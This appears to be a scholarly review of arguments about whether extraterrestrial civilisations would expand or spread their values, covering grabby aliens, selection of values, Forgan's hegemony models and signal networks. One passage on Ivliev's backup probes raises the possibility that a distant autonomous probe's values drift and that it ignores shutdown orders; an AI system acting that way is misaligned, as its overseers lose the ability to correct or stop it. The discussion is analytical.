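Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008) doubts that advanced civilisations would want more territory. He compares two deliberately extreme models. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star, using more and more resources and supporting more and more minds. The "city-state" stays close to its home star, perhaps fetching material from nearby systems, and tries to use its resources more efficiently, above all for computation. He argues that past a certain size, expansion makes a civilisation less efficient, because signals between its parts take longer to arrive, carry less information and pick up noise.

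Ćirković's main argument is that advanced civilisations would lack the evolved urge to expand. Natural selection rewards organisms that have many offspring and fill every available niche, and he thinks this played a significant part in the human colonisation of the Earth. But he assumes that advanced civilisations will be postbiological (uploaded minds or robots, for example), with no genes to pass on, no infants to protect, and the ability to copy themselves easily whenever they liked. He finds it odd that technological optimists explain human expansion by evolution and then expect beings no longer subject to natural selection to keep expanding. These beings also wouldn't have to move when their star died. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and by his account the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times as much.

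Instrumental convergence suggests that even an uploaded mind with no wish to breed still needs matter and energy to pursue its other goals. A city-state that wants to run as many computations as possible could use a second star. Distance would hamper a single, closely connected mind, but many computations don't need to communicate with each other. Ćirković's argument therefore works best if advanced civilisations have goals that need only modest resources, or that need everything in one place. He shows that the biological reasons for expansion may lapse, but the other reasons remain.

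He says very little about the reason that matters most here. He mentions religious fervour and moral superiority as past causes of expansion, and states without explanation that neither is likely to matter much in advanced civilisations. Wanting to spread one's values is different from wanting descendants, as shown by the Jesuits, who took vows of chastity and crossed the world in search of converts.

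Ćirković also argues that empires lose more than they gain, as he says Spain and Portugal clearly did, and that costs rise steeply if someone already lives in the target system and resists. Colonists would contaminate or replace local life, and taking resources that another species controls would be aggression. Forces large enough to hold an empire also tempt tyrants at home. These are good arguments against occupying B, but not against sending B a message. His city-states would still watch the galaxy with what he calls "big eyes" and "big ears", including tiny probes, as Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad. He also mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might contain a neighbour that tried to build an empire. If they did, they would be imposing a norm against expansion on someone who had not accepted it.

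Ćirković admits that his appeal to human history, which has had countless city-states but no more than two dozen empires, is his weakest argument. The Greek cities fit this argument poorly. They founded daughter cities from Spain to the Black Sea, which took on their gods and customs, and Athens also acquired an empire.

### Would messages destroy something valuable?

In *The Transcension Hypothesis*, Smart (2012) proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing until they reach something like a black hole, where different civilisations may eventually merge. Neighbours are too far apart to exchange many messages before this happens, so in practice they could only send one-way messages or probes. But a message would lead its recipients to develop along similar lines, leaving them with less to contribute to the merger. Smart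 suggests that all advanced civilisations might therefore adopt an ethical rule against sending anything, which would help to explain why we hear nothing.

The black holes are speculative, but the point about diversity doesn't depend on them. If A has worked on science and ethics for a million years, it has little to learn from a civilisation that learned everything from A. B's conclusions are more informative to A if B reached them independently, for the same reason that a court keeps witnesses from comparing their stories. If A wanted to find out whether its own values were correct, it would have an especially good reason to keep quiet, because B's agreement would be evidence only if A had not prompted it.

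Even so, silence isn't always best for diversity. If B is about to destroy itself, a warning from A might make B a little more like A, but without the warning there would be no B. A could also send information that widened B's choices, such as a catalogue of ways other worlds have lived. Smart's rule doesn't allow for such cases. He says that civilisations which resist transcension would be "developmental failures" and statistically very rare, but the rule would have to hold almost everywhere, and even rare exceptions may be too many.

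### Quiet expansion and the single dissenter

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that some civilisations would expand even if they had lost all interest in empire. He starts from Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will increasingly leave their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in colonising the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that prestige is no reason to expand, but he thinks the AI would still make small backup probes carrying archives, genomes and the means to build more equipment, because a civilisation with only one home can lose everything in one disaster.

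Sending out backups would take few resources. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, as much energy as humanity now uses in two or three seconds. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within a hundred light years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

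Ivliev summarises the case as an inequality, *pV > c*, where *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy or reset a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value the civilisation puts on surviving and preserving its heritage, and *c* is the cost of the backups. He says *c* is so tiny that even a small *p* satisfies the inequality.

The inequality overstates the case for backups because it assumes that they always work and never do harm. If *s* is the chance that they work and *D* is the expected damage from those that go wrong, the condition becomes *psV > c + D*. Launching probes may take almost no resources, but *D* includes the risk that a backup's values drift until it becomes a rival of the civilisation that sent it. Ivliev wants strict limits on replication and says that the senders would keep the authority to shut any probe down. But an order to a probe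 a hundred light years away takes a century to arrive, and it works only if the probe obeys. A civilisation therefore has a strong reason to work out how to preserve its values in backups before sending them.

Backups preserve the sender's values without spreading them to strangers. Ivliev thinks ethical civilisations might observe living worlds without landing on them, and that the first wave might contain no settlers, weapons or ambassadors. Still, if B found a self-repairing factory on one of its moons, it could not easily tell what the factory was for.

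Ivliev argues that a single exception defeats theories of universal restraint, the same objection Forgan raised against the zoo hypothesis. One old civilisation that wanted backups could seed a large region over millions of years. He similarly replies to Smart that a civilisation can use nearly all its resources for inward computation and still devote a tiny fraction to probes.

The same problem arises within a civilisation. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out that an extraterrestrial population could be as divided as ours, with different ethical views, abilities and loyalties. One of Ćirković's city-states might hold a trillion contented minds and a few thousand who wanted to leave, and that minority could launch a ten-kilogram probe with its own resources.

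The majority could stop them, as governments stop private armies, so restraint wouldn't require everyone to agree. But the enforcers would have to catch every launch for as long as the civilisation lasted. Ivliev takes the absence of any known probes near us as a sign that no old civilisation with this technology arose within reach. Successful enforcement would also explain their absence, but it would take far more coordination.

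The dissenter argument also supports expansion more than it supports value transmission. A faction that leaves home for safety, or to get away from its neighbours, may have no interest in converting anyone. Its values might still become widespread through selection, because it expanded and others didn't, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

### Selfish and universalist civilisations

Baum and colleagues reason that any extraterrestrials we meet will probably be far stronger than we are, so the outcome will depend mostly on what they want. They distinguish selfish ethics, in which a civilisation places intrinsic value only on its own members' lives, happiness or other goods, from universalist ethics, in which it places equal intrinsic value on those things whoever has them. Human ethics is often selfish in this sense, counting only human lives and happiness.

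A selfish civilisation does not accept the first premise of the argument for spreading values. It might ignore us, trade with us or take resources from the asteroid belt, but it would not try to spread its values unless it benefited from our sharing them. A universalist civilisation accepts the premise by definition, so it has a standing reason to want to change us, even though its ethics sound kinder.

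How a universalist civilisation would treat us depends on what it tries to maximise. Baum and colleagues first describe such a civilisation as one that wants to maximise everyone's interests, and then, more precisely, as one that maximises some valued thing, such as life, wherever it occurs. A civilisation that served our interests would start by finding out what we wanted, and might go on to cure our diseases. A civilisation that maximised life might also cure our diseases, but because humans clear forests and drive other species to extinction, it might restrain us to protect other life on Earth. A civilisation that maximised happiness might calculate that the matter in our cities could support many more happy minds in some other form. It would count our loss in full, but would still convert the cities if the gain in happiness was greater.

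A universalist civilisation might also harm us to protect others. If it expected humanity to overrun a dozen younger worlds, it would have to weigh those worlds' interests along with ours. It could attack us without any selfish motive, which might make it harder to bribe.

Baum and colleagues observe that selfishness often drives human conflicts, even when people say they are fighting for liberty or against oppression. B would have trouble telling a real universalist from a selfish civilisation that had learned to talk like one, and in the cases above, even a real universalist would not reassure B much.

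### Would others use the stars as well as we would?

Longtermists ask a similar question about humanity. If we died out, would another civilisation use the stars we would have used, and would the universe be worse as a result? Riché (2025) proposes two hypotheses for study in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as the others would.

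Riché's best estimate is that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources humanity would have claimed. If they used those resources as well as we would, human extinction would reduce the value at stake by about 16%. The loss would be 58% if they used them half as well, while extinction would increase the value by 26% if they used them one and a half times as well. Riché concludes that, if both hypotheses are largely true, longtermists should worry less about whether humanity colonises space and more about what it does there. He also suggests giving early AI systems a preference against colonising space, so that a badly aligned AI would not take stars that a better civilisation might use.

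The 84% figure depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us, who will decide whatever we decide. Evidential decision theory lets people consider what their choice reveals about their copies' choices, while causal decision theory counts only what their own choice causes. Universes with more civilisations contain more copies, up to a point, so someone who counts copies should give crowded universes more weight. Someone who doesn't should give more weight to empty universes, where humanity could claim the most. Riché accepts that his saturation hypothesis may be largely wrong under causal decision theory. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom he quotes, thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

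There is less evidence on the similarity hypothesis. Riché offers two arguments for it. The first is that we know so little about the far future that our estimates for different civilisations should be close together. The second is that the conditions for becoming spacefaring may be so restrictive that only fairly similar species succeed. Against it, he quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who argue that our considered preferences probably depend on human brains and human culture, so we should prefer that our own descendants colonise space. He also quotes Brian Tomasik, who imagines other animals in our place and guesses that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, and chimpanzees a much less compassionate one. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that we have a sample of one. Our species has extended moral concern from the tribe to other humans and partly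 to animals, but has also committed genocide and invented factory farming.

MacAskill replied to Riché in Tremlett's symposium, before reading his posts. He was sympathetic, and said that the existence of other civilisations had long been one of his reasons for favouring work on the quality of the future over preventing total extinction. He thought it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. But he objected to assuming that humanity is typical. Suppose that our civilisation will be worth *V*, and that we could raise this to *V+* or lower it to *V−* if we all worked on it. If an alien civilisation is worth the same as ours, it could be worth any of the three, and picking *V* seems arbitrary. MacAskill would rather compare our prospects with those of a civilisation drawn at random. He thinks that if people can change how well the future goes, they can also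 reasonably judge that we are doing quite a bit better or worse than average.

Riché answered that this was probably not a serious problem as long as *V+* and *V−* were within about 1% of *V*. That is hard to reconcile with his own priorities. If everyone on Earth working together could change the value of our future by only 1%, preventing extinction would still look like the better cause, since even on his figures extinction would lose 16%. But MacAskill's objection doesn't show that humanity is above average. Reformers on other worlds may be raising their own *V* too, and nobody knows how we compare with them.

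John thought the similarity hypothesis implausible because he has some control over what humans will do and none over what aliens will do. Riché replied that his hypothesis was about the expected value of each kind of civilisation, not anyone's power to change it. But John's assumption that he can't influence aliens matters a lot, because if other civilisations will hold most of the stars and use them badly by our standards, changing their values could do more good than anything we do with our own share, provided we can reach them.

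## Would the values that spread best win out whatever civilisations want?

Even if most civilisations have no wish to spread their values, the few that do could end up holding nearly all the territory. Suppose 10,000 civilisations arise and 9,999 of them fill one galaxy each, which is a generous assumption because many would probably never leave their own planetary system. If the remaining one expands to a million galaxies, it will hold about 99% of all occupied territory. We can therefore infer very little about what most of the universe will be like from what the typical civilisation wants.

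An expanding civilisation can spread its values without wanting to convert anyone, as can a faction that leaves home for safety, because their values will go wherever their people or machines go.

### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues modelled this idea in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). A "grabby" civilisation expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and keeps them unless another grabby civilisation takes them. Anyone born inside such a region could tell that another civilisation already controlled it.

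The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer. If those stars can support life, most of the opportunities for it are still to come. Humans look earlier still if evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing *n* hard steps within a time *t* grows as *tⁿ*, so with six steps a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival by setting a deadline, because once they have filled space, no new civilisation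 can find itself in a universe that seems empty, as ours does.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power *n*.** Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. If *e* hard steps divided up Earth's habitable window of 5.4 billion years, each interval should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The first interval suggests about twelve steps and the second about four. After some adjustments, the model uses a power of 6, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
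- **The birth rate.** Humanity might produce a grabby civilisation within the next ten million years or so. If our place and time are typical of such births, today's date is a sample from which to estimate how often they happen.
- **The speed of expansion.** We see no vast altered regions in the sky. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, we probably would, because their light would reach us long before they did. If they expand almost as fast as light, they arrive soon after they become visible, and few observers ever see them coming. This suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

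From these, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They also estimate that we can expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than one civilisation in ten thousand turns grabby.

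These estimates depend on the hard steps, which Mills and others forcefully challenged in 2025, as Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Kipping's own model doesn't rely on them. Its only inputs are the rate at which galaxies produce some self-spreading "infection", such as replicating probes, the speed at which it travels, and the earliest time it could start. If infections travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. If they travel near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. The filled fraction is 1 − e^(−*kλ*), where *λ* is the rate of new infections and *k* depends on the other assumptions, so if one rate leaves the universe half full, a rate ten times higher leaves it 99.9% full.

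Kipping's result makes the selection argument less dependent on one theory of evolution, but it doesn't show that anyone is expanding. Nobody seems to have filled the region we live in, which may mean that nobody has ever launched such probes. A runaway replicator would also count as an infection in this model, even if it valued nothing.

The empty sky is weaker evidence against expansion if expansion is hard to see. Ivliev argues that small machines could spread without making the changes that Hanson and colleagues expect us to notice. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, raises the possibility that selection on a cosmic scale wipes out species that advertise themselves. Selection would then favour caution as well as growth, and the most successful civilisations might expand very discreetly.

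### Which values would selection favour?

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* holds that, other things being equal, the civilisations with the most territory will have the values that most encourage expansion. Almost any goal gives a civilisation some reason to expand (instrumental convergence), but some goals give it a stronger reason than others. A civilisation that values spreading for its own sake will probably settle more planets than one that hates the thought of polluting space.

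Buhler thinks competition within a civilisation matters far more than competition between civilisations, unless the civilisation locks in its values early, because there is much more room for selection among its members and colonies. Advanced AI might speed up this selection. He also cites Robin Hanson's idea that we live in a "dream time", when many people can believe and value almost anything and still get by. Members of a civilisation organised around expansion may not have that freedom.

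Buhler calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. One objection is that advanced civilisations might all discover the same moral truth. He doubts this, partly because true values need not be the most competitive. If a civilisation locked in its values early, selection within it would stop, leaving only the weaker selection between civilisations. He takes most seriously the possibility that agents with very different values would all expand first and pursue their other goals afterwards. A race for territory would then do little to favour some of their values over others.

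A commenter on Buhler's post guessed that selection is extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, noting that the people now seeking control of advanced AI seem only somewhat grabbier than average. Buhler replied that humans haven't begun to colonise space, so the relevant contest has hardly started.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, whom Buhler cites, argued in 2012 that civilisations with richer values need not fall behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading happy and interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. The Eudaimonians' probes can spread almost as fast as the Locusts' because the Eudaimonians wait until the frontier has moved on before they start creating happy lives.

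Waiting to create happy lives would barely slow the Eudaimonians. An interstellar probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge amount of technical knowledge, and instructions to create happy lives later would add perhaps a billionth to its data. Shulman suggests that this might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had gone ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Settling space may also use only a tiny part of the resources it yields. *Relativistic Colonization* reports Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy.

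Even a much larger handicap might not matter much between two civilisations. Suppose they start a billion light years apart, one expanding at 0.50 of the speed of light and the other at 0.49. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they meet after about 1.01 billion years, when the faster has covered 505 million light years and the slower 495 million. The slower one could have covered half the distance by starting about 20 million years earlier. In one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, the middle half of grabby civilisations arise over about six billion years, so an early start would usually matter far more than a 2% difference in speed.

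In unlimited space, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one. But in this example it would have to travel at least 50 billion light years to do so, and cosmic expansion makes such distances unreachable.

So selection between civilisations would strongly favour those that expand over those that don't, but would barely distinguish among those that expand at similar speeds. A civilisation that loves music can postpone making it for a billion years, but one that refuses to settle any system with native life has to give up those systems. Another commenter on Buhler's post imagines that the most advanced technology requires running programs that suffer. Civilisations that refused to run them would fall behind, unless they could reach the same technology another way. Shulman's reply therefore applies better to goals that a civilisation can postpone than to limits on how it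 may expand, such as non-interference.

### Competition within a single front

Settlers within a single expanding front compete again at every star, whereas two civilisations expanding towards each other divide the space between them only once. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes a wave in which "seeds" grow into colonies around stars and then launch new seeds towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed systems, only the colonists with the highest sustainable average speed will tend to stay near the edge. Hanson uses this to predict how long colonists would stay at each star and how many seeds they would launch, without needing to know what they wanted.

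Small differences in growth can add up quickly. Suppose half the colonies at the edge devote some of their resources to art and consequently found 2% fewer new colonies per generation than the others. After 100 generations, the art-lovers' share of the edge has fallen from 50% to about 12%. After 500, it is about one colony in 24,000. If each generation settles ten light years further out, 500 generations cover only 5,000 light years, a small part of the galaxy. For two separate civilisations, the same 2% handicap reduced the slower one's share of the space between them by only half a percentage point.

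Shulman's strategy would help them too. If they put off art until they were well behind the frontier, they might found new colonies almost as fast as anyone. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, even a billion generations would hardly change their share.

However, they would have to remember why they were racing. A lineage makes no art while it stays at the edge, so one that has forgotten about art does just as well. Selection would therefore neither remove nor preserve the postponed value. Shulman expects machines to preserve their goals by comparing copies and correcting errors, which should make mutations far rarer than in living things. That would guard against copying mistakes, but it might not stop a colony of intelligent minds from deciding, after ten thousand years of racing, that they had always cared about racing itself. Settlers could also agree on rules against wasteful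 racing, if someone could enforce them.

### Spreading by appeal

Values can also spread when others choose to adopt them, and what makes a value attractive may have little to do with what makes its holders expand. Every civilisation might come to value leisure, for example, without that leading any of them to launch probes.

*Why the Culture Wins* (2017), by the philosopher Joseph Heath, explores this kind of competition through the Culture, a spacefaring society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Heath argues that human cultures have historically competed largely through the institutions they supported. A culture that helped people cooperate made its society rich or powerful, and others then copied it or had to submit to it. European schoolboys were still memorising Cicero a thousand years after the fall of Rome. Han culture spread through China largely because of its imperial bureaucracy and competitive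 examinations.

Other ideas spread because they get people to pass them on, as chain letters do. Heath contrasts Confucianism, which helped to build stable states but had little reach beyond them, with Christianity, which he thinks was worse at building states but made many believers want to convert others. The Chinese sent fleets to Africa in the fifteenth century, found nothing that interested them and went home. The Europeans stayed, having brought priests who saw millions of souls to save.

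Over the past century, nearly every society has come to accept the need for a market economy and a bureaucratic state. Heath thinks these institutions now solve most of the practical problems that cultures used to solve, so American, Japanese and European cultures are about equally useful. They increasingly compete on how readily people copy them.

Banks imagines an extreme case of this in the Culture, where machines called Minds make the important decisions, nobody has to work, and a drone follows each serious criminal to prevent another crime. People can live as long as they like, change their bodies at will and release drugs from their own glands. Heath argues that once the practical problems are solved, the culture that best appeals to humanoid tastes will win. Horza, the protagonist of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he finds the Culture shallow, even though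 he knows how many people envy it.

But the Culture interferes in less advanced societies instead of relying on its charm. Its Contact section works openly or secretly to make sure that the "good guys" win, and a branch called Special Circumstances does the work that would otherwise violate the Culture's principles. Heath calls this the opposite of *Star Trek*'s Prime Directive. He expects most readers to approve, since it seems wrong for a powerful civilisation to stand by while a fascist dictatorship defeats a democracy. Yet the good guys are whoever shares the Culture's values, including its more contentious ones. Machines run the Culture, and Contact works to keep people who deny machines moral standing from gaining power. The Culture's members believe they are helping justice to prevail, but to an outsider they are turning every society they meet into another Culture.

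Heath says they keep doing it because Contact's good works give them a purpose. People who can have or become anything have little basis for choosing one life over another, and their hobbies make no difference to anyone. The Idirans, a militant religious empire, think the Culture is decadent and expect it to give up quickly, but it fights on in a war that kills more than 851 billion. Heath argues that defeat would have destroyed the belief that gave either side its purpose. He concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. He compares it to *Star Trek*'s Borg, who assimilate everyone they meet, except that Banks gets us to sympathise with the Culture.

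The conclusion goes too far. Contact may both spread the Culture and free people from tyrants, and spreading the Culture doesn't show that freeing people is only a pretext. A better test would be whether Contact helps a society when doing so would make that society less like the Culture. One reader of Heath's essay objected that, by Heath's reasoning, every society resembles the Borg. The Culture is also a poor example of values winning by appeal alone, since its agents secretly intervene to make sure the right side wins.

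The novels are not evidence of how often any of this would happen. Banks decided that the Culture would win, and gave it practically unlimited energy and many humanoid neighbours who could enjoy what it offered. Fiction can still show that a way of spreading values makes sense, and reveal motives that a model of expanding spheres leaves out. Heath's evidence for his theory comes from human history, where everyone involved belongs to the same species. A civilisation that evolved separately might see nothing attractive in drug glands or endless leisure.

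Selection by territory and selection by appeal can also favour opposing values. Another reader argued that people in the Culture would have few children and eventually lose out to groups like the Amish, who reject liberal society and have many. Someone replied that this would happen only if the children kept their parents' way of life. Similarly, a fast-growing colony would not spread its values if its children preferred the neighbours' culture.

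Expansion has the advantage over persuasion while space is empty, because there is nobody to persuade. Once civilisations have claimed all the territory, one can spread its values further only by changing its neighbours' minds or taking their territory. Hanson and colleagues leave open what happens then.

### Will competition or choice decide?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming, which nobody chose for humanity. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move, die or take up farming.

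Deliberate choice seems to matter more today. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi considers this an economic disadvantage. But he suspects that technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate costly practices. If technology stopped advancing, as it would have in a mature civilisation, selection would have more time to work. But such a civilisation might have AI systems that never died and could restore their earlier goals if those goals drifted, so it could lock in its values before selection changed them.

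Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among independent actors, and a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least:

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

With made-up probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. Assadi gives no estimate of his own and argues only that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

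All three look harder to rely on among the stars. A government would have to control settlers at the frontier and last for a very long time. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of Earth's habitable future. Independent actors can sometimes manage without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them and enforced the system themselves. But they could watch each other's boats, and settlers around neighbouring stars would see what the others were doing only years later, because light takes that long to travel between them.

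Defence may be more promising. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. In space, a strong defensive advantage would similarly let a civilisation keep less competitive values, although it would not stop others from claiming the empty stars. Once Shulman's Eudaimonians turn from racing to creating happy lives, they too can keep their territory only if they can hold off Locusts who go on putting everything into growth.

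Assadi sets aside a further difficulty that Lukas Finnveden raised with him. Even if a civilisation controlled competition among its own members, it might face the problem again each time it met a civilisation from another planet.

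## How far can one civilisation's influence reach?

The first civilisation in the galaxy may have been alone for a very long time. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, asked how such a civilisation might affect all the later ones. If it survived, it could meet each new civilisation as it emerged and steer it towards a common culture. Separate civilisations might then agree to leave Earth alone, as the zoo hypothesis requires.

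Hair simulated when civilisations would appear, using a bell curve for their arrival times. Very few arrivals fall in the curve's early tail, so the first and second can be far apart in time. In this simplified model, the first civilisation could be alone for up to 300 million years, long enough for light to cross the galaxy about 3,000 times.

### The hegemony parameter

The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan objected that Hair had considered time but not distance. To shape B from the start, A has to reach it before it develops customs of its own, and that depends on how far away it is. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, Forgan combines time and distance in a "hegemony parameter":

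*H* = *c*²*T*² − *d*²

Here *T* is the time between the two civilisations' arrivals, *d* is the distance between them, and *c* is the speed of light. A civilisation "arrives" when it builds its first radio telescope, or something equivalent, and can receive interstellar messages. Light travels a distance *cT* between the two arrivals, so:

- if *H* is positive, A's signal can reach B before B arrives;
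- if *H* is zero, the signal gets there at the moment B arrives;
- if *H* is negative, B arrives first and starts out without A's influence.

Suppose B lies 10,000 light years from A. If B matures 4,000 years after A, *H* is 4,000² − 10,000², or −84 million square light years, and A's signal arrives 6,000 years after B matures. If B matures a million years after A, *H* is positive and the signal arrives 990,000 years before B matures. A spacecraft travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take the whole million years and arrive just as B matured.

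Forgan first tested the idea on a toy model with between 100 and 10,000 civilisations. He placed them at random in a ring 23,000 to 29,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy, roughly where the Sun is, and drew their arrival times from a bell curve, as Hair had. He ran each of five versions 10,000 times and calculated *H* for each civilisation and the next one to arrive. A positive *H* for every pair would mean an unbroken "chain of culture", with each civilisation able to influence its successor from the start, but *H* varied between positive and negative and averaged about zero.

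Forgan then used more realistic simulations, which model how the galaxy's stars and planets formed, and ran 30 for each of two scenarios. In the "Rare Earth" scenario, complex life seldom develops and the gaps between arrivals reach about 300 million years, but the chain still broke at least once in every simulation. In the more crowded scenario, typical gaps were under a million years and *H* was almost always negative. He concluded that the galaxy would probably contain several partial hegemonies and no total one.

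However, the paper's values of *H* seem too low. Forgan says that an *H* of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs gives the earlier civilisation a head start of about 50 million years, but light crosses the square root of that, 45 kiloparsecs, in only about 150,000 years. The toy model's results are also hard to reconcile with its settings. No two points on the ring are more than about 60,000 light years apart. With 10,000 civilisations and a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, the average gap between arrivals is about 380,000 years even at the busiest time, so *H* should be positive for most pairs. A mistake in the units for the speed of light could explain both discrepancies.

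With the stated settings, the chain would still break several hundred times if there were 10,000 civilisations. With only 100, it would stay unbroken in more than 90% of runs. Forgan is right that distance matters, but it seems to prevent total hegemony only when there are many civilisations.

### One club or several cliques?

The chain of culture is also a demanding test, because a break between the fifty-seventh and fifty-eighth civilisations would hardly matter if the first civilisation were still broadcasting to both. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, therefore gave civilisations limited lifetimes and counted the groups that formed. The first civilisation to appear leads the first group, which includes every civilisation that can communicate with it before either dies out. The earliest civilisation left over starts a second group, and so on. Forgan calls a single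 group a galactic club and multiple groups cliques.

Forgan ran the model 30 times for each combination of settings, and most combinations produced cliques. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their arrival times had a standard deviation of a million years, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, practically every civilisation formed its own group unless there were more than 300. Hair had wanted arrivals to be spread out, so that the first civilisation would have a long time alone, but in this model a club needs them to be close together. It is hard to see what would synchronise them. Gamma-ray bursts might sterilise many planets at once, so that life on them started again at the same time, but the bursts reach only thousands of light years.

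The paper gives different figures for how long civilisations would have to last. In the runs with 500 civilisations, the average lifetime had to exceed about 250,000 years for a single club to form. The figure is several million years in the abstract and much more than one million in the conclusions. These figures are compatible if 250,000 years is a minimum that doesn't guarantee a club. A group includes only civilisations in direct contact with its leader, and 500 arrivals with a standard deviation of a million years would be spread over about six million years. The leader would have to survive for most of that time to meet them all.

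Forgan compares the 250,000-year threshold with the age of our species. He dates the oldest known human fossils to about 190,000 years ago and suggests that humanity might be about halfway through its span. But his model counts a civilisation's lifetime from when it can first communicate across space, which humans have been able to do for only about a century.

He also concludes that a single ancient civilisation would fail to unite the galaxy, but his evidence is weak. He gave lifetimes a low average and a wide spread, which produces some very long-lived civilisations but doesn't ensure that the first is one of them. The most distant points in this model are about 65,000 light years apart. If the first civilisation did broadcast for 300 million years, its signal could arrive too late only for civilisations that arose in its first 65,000 years, and on Hair's account there would probably be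 none. Within one galaxy, then, a sender's reach depends mainly on how long it lasts and keeps sending.

Both of Forgan's papers count only influence that arrives before the recipient matures, but mature societies can also change their minds. Japan had governed itself for well over a thousand years when it borrowed much of its 1889 constitution from Prussia. Forgan accepts that cliques might agree on common rules after they meet, that they might "agree to disagree", or that a dominant clique might force its rules on the rest. The model also leaves out the movement of stars, which would gradually mix the cliques, and changes in a clique's norms as new members join.

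The cliques overlap in space from the beginning, so two neighbouring civilisations may belong to different ones. If one clique wanted nobody to contact Earth, members of another clique could be living nearby without ever having accepted that rule. Crawford borrows the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that many civilisations would all keep the same rules.

### Messages that outlive their senders

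Forgan's groups also leave out relays. If A reaches B and B reaches C, A may influence C without direct contact. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (Tsumura, 2026) models this for civilisations that appear at different times, broadcast and listen for a limited period, and then fall silent. The key quantity is "contactability", the average number of other living civilisations within detection range.

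If all civilisations lived at the same time, a network spanning the galaxy would need a contactability of about 4.5. But a signal keeps travelling after its sender has died, so it can link civilisations that never coexisted. This lowers the threshold to about 1.3 for one-way listening over short ranges. For relays, the threshold is between about 1.1 and 1.5, as long as the detection range is no greater than the distance light travels in one civilisation's lifetime. A chain of relays can continue for many generations because some civilisations are born just as the message is passing and have their whole lives to forward it.

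Conversations are much rarer than detections. Suppose the detection range equals the distance light travels in one lifetime, and contactability is 2.75. Tsumura uses 2.75 as a benchmark because a perfect survey from Earth would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing if the figure were any higher, though nobody has carried out such a survey. Each civilisation would then hear 5.5 others on average during its lifetime, but would complete an exchange with only 0.9, meaning that a reply reaches the sender in time. Better receivers could extend the range, but wouldn't give a civilisation more time to wait for a reply. At about twice the range, with the same contactability, it would still hear 5.5 others but complete an exchange with only 0.2, and a sender would have only about a 9% chance of still transmitting when someone detected its signal.

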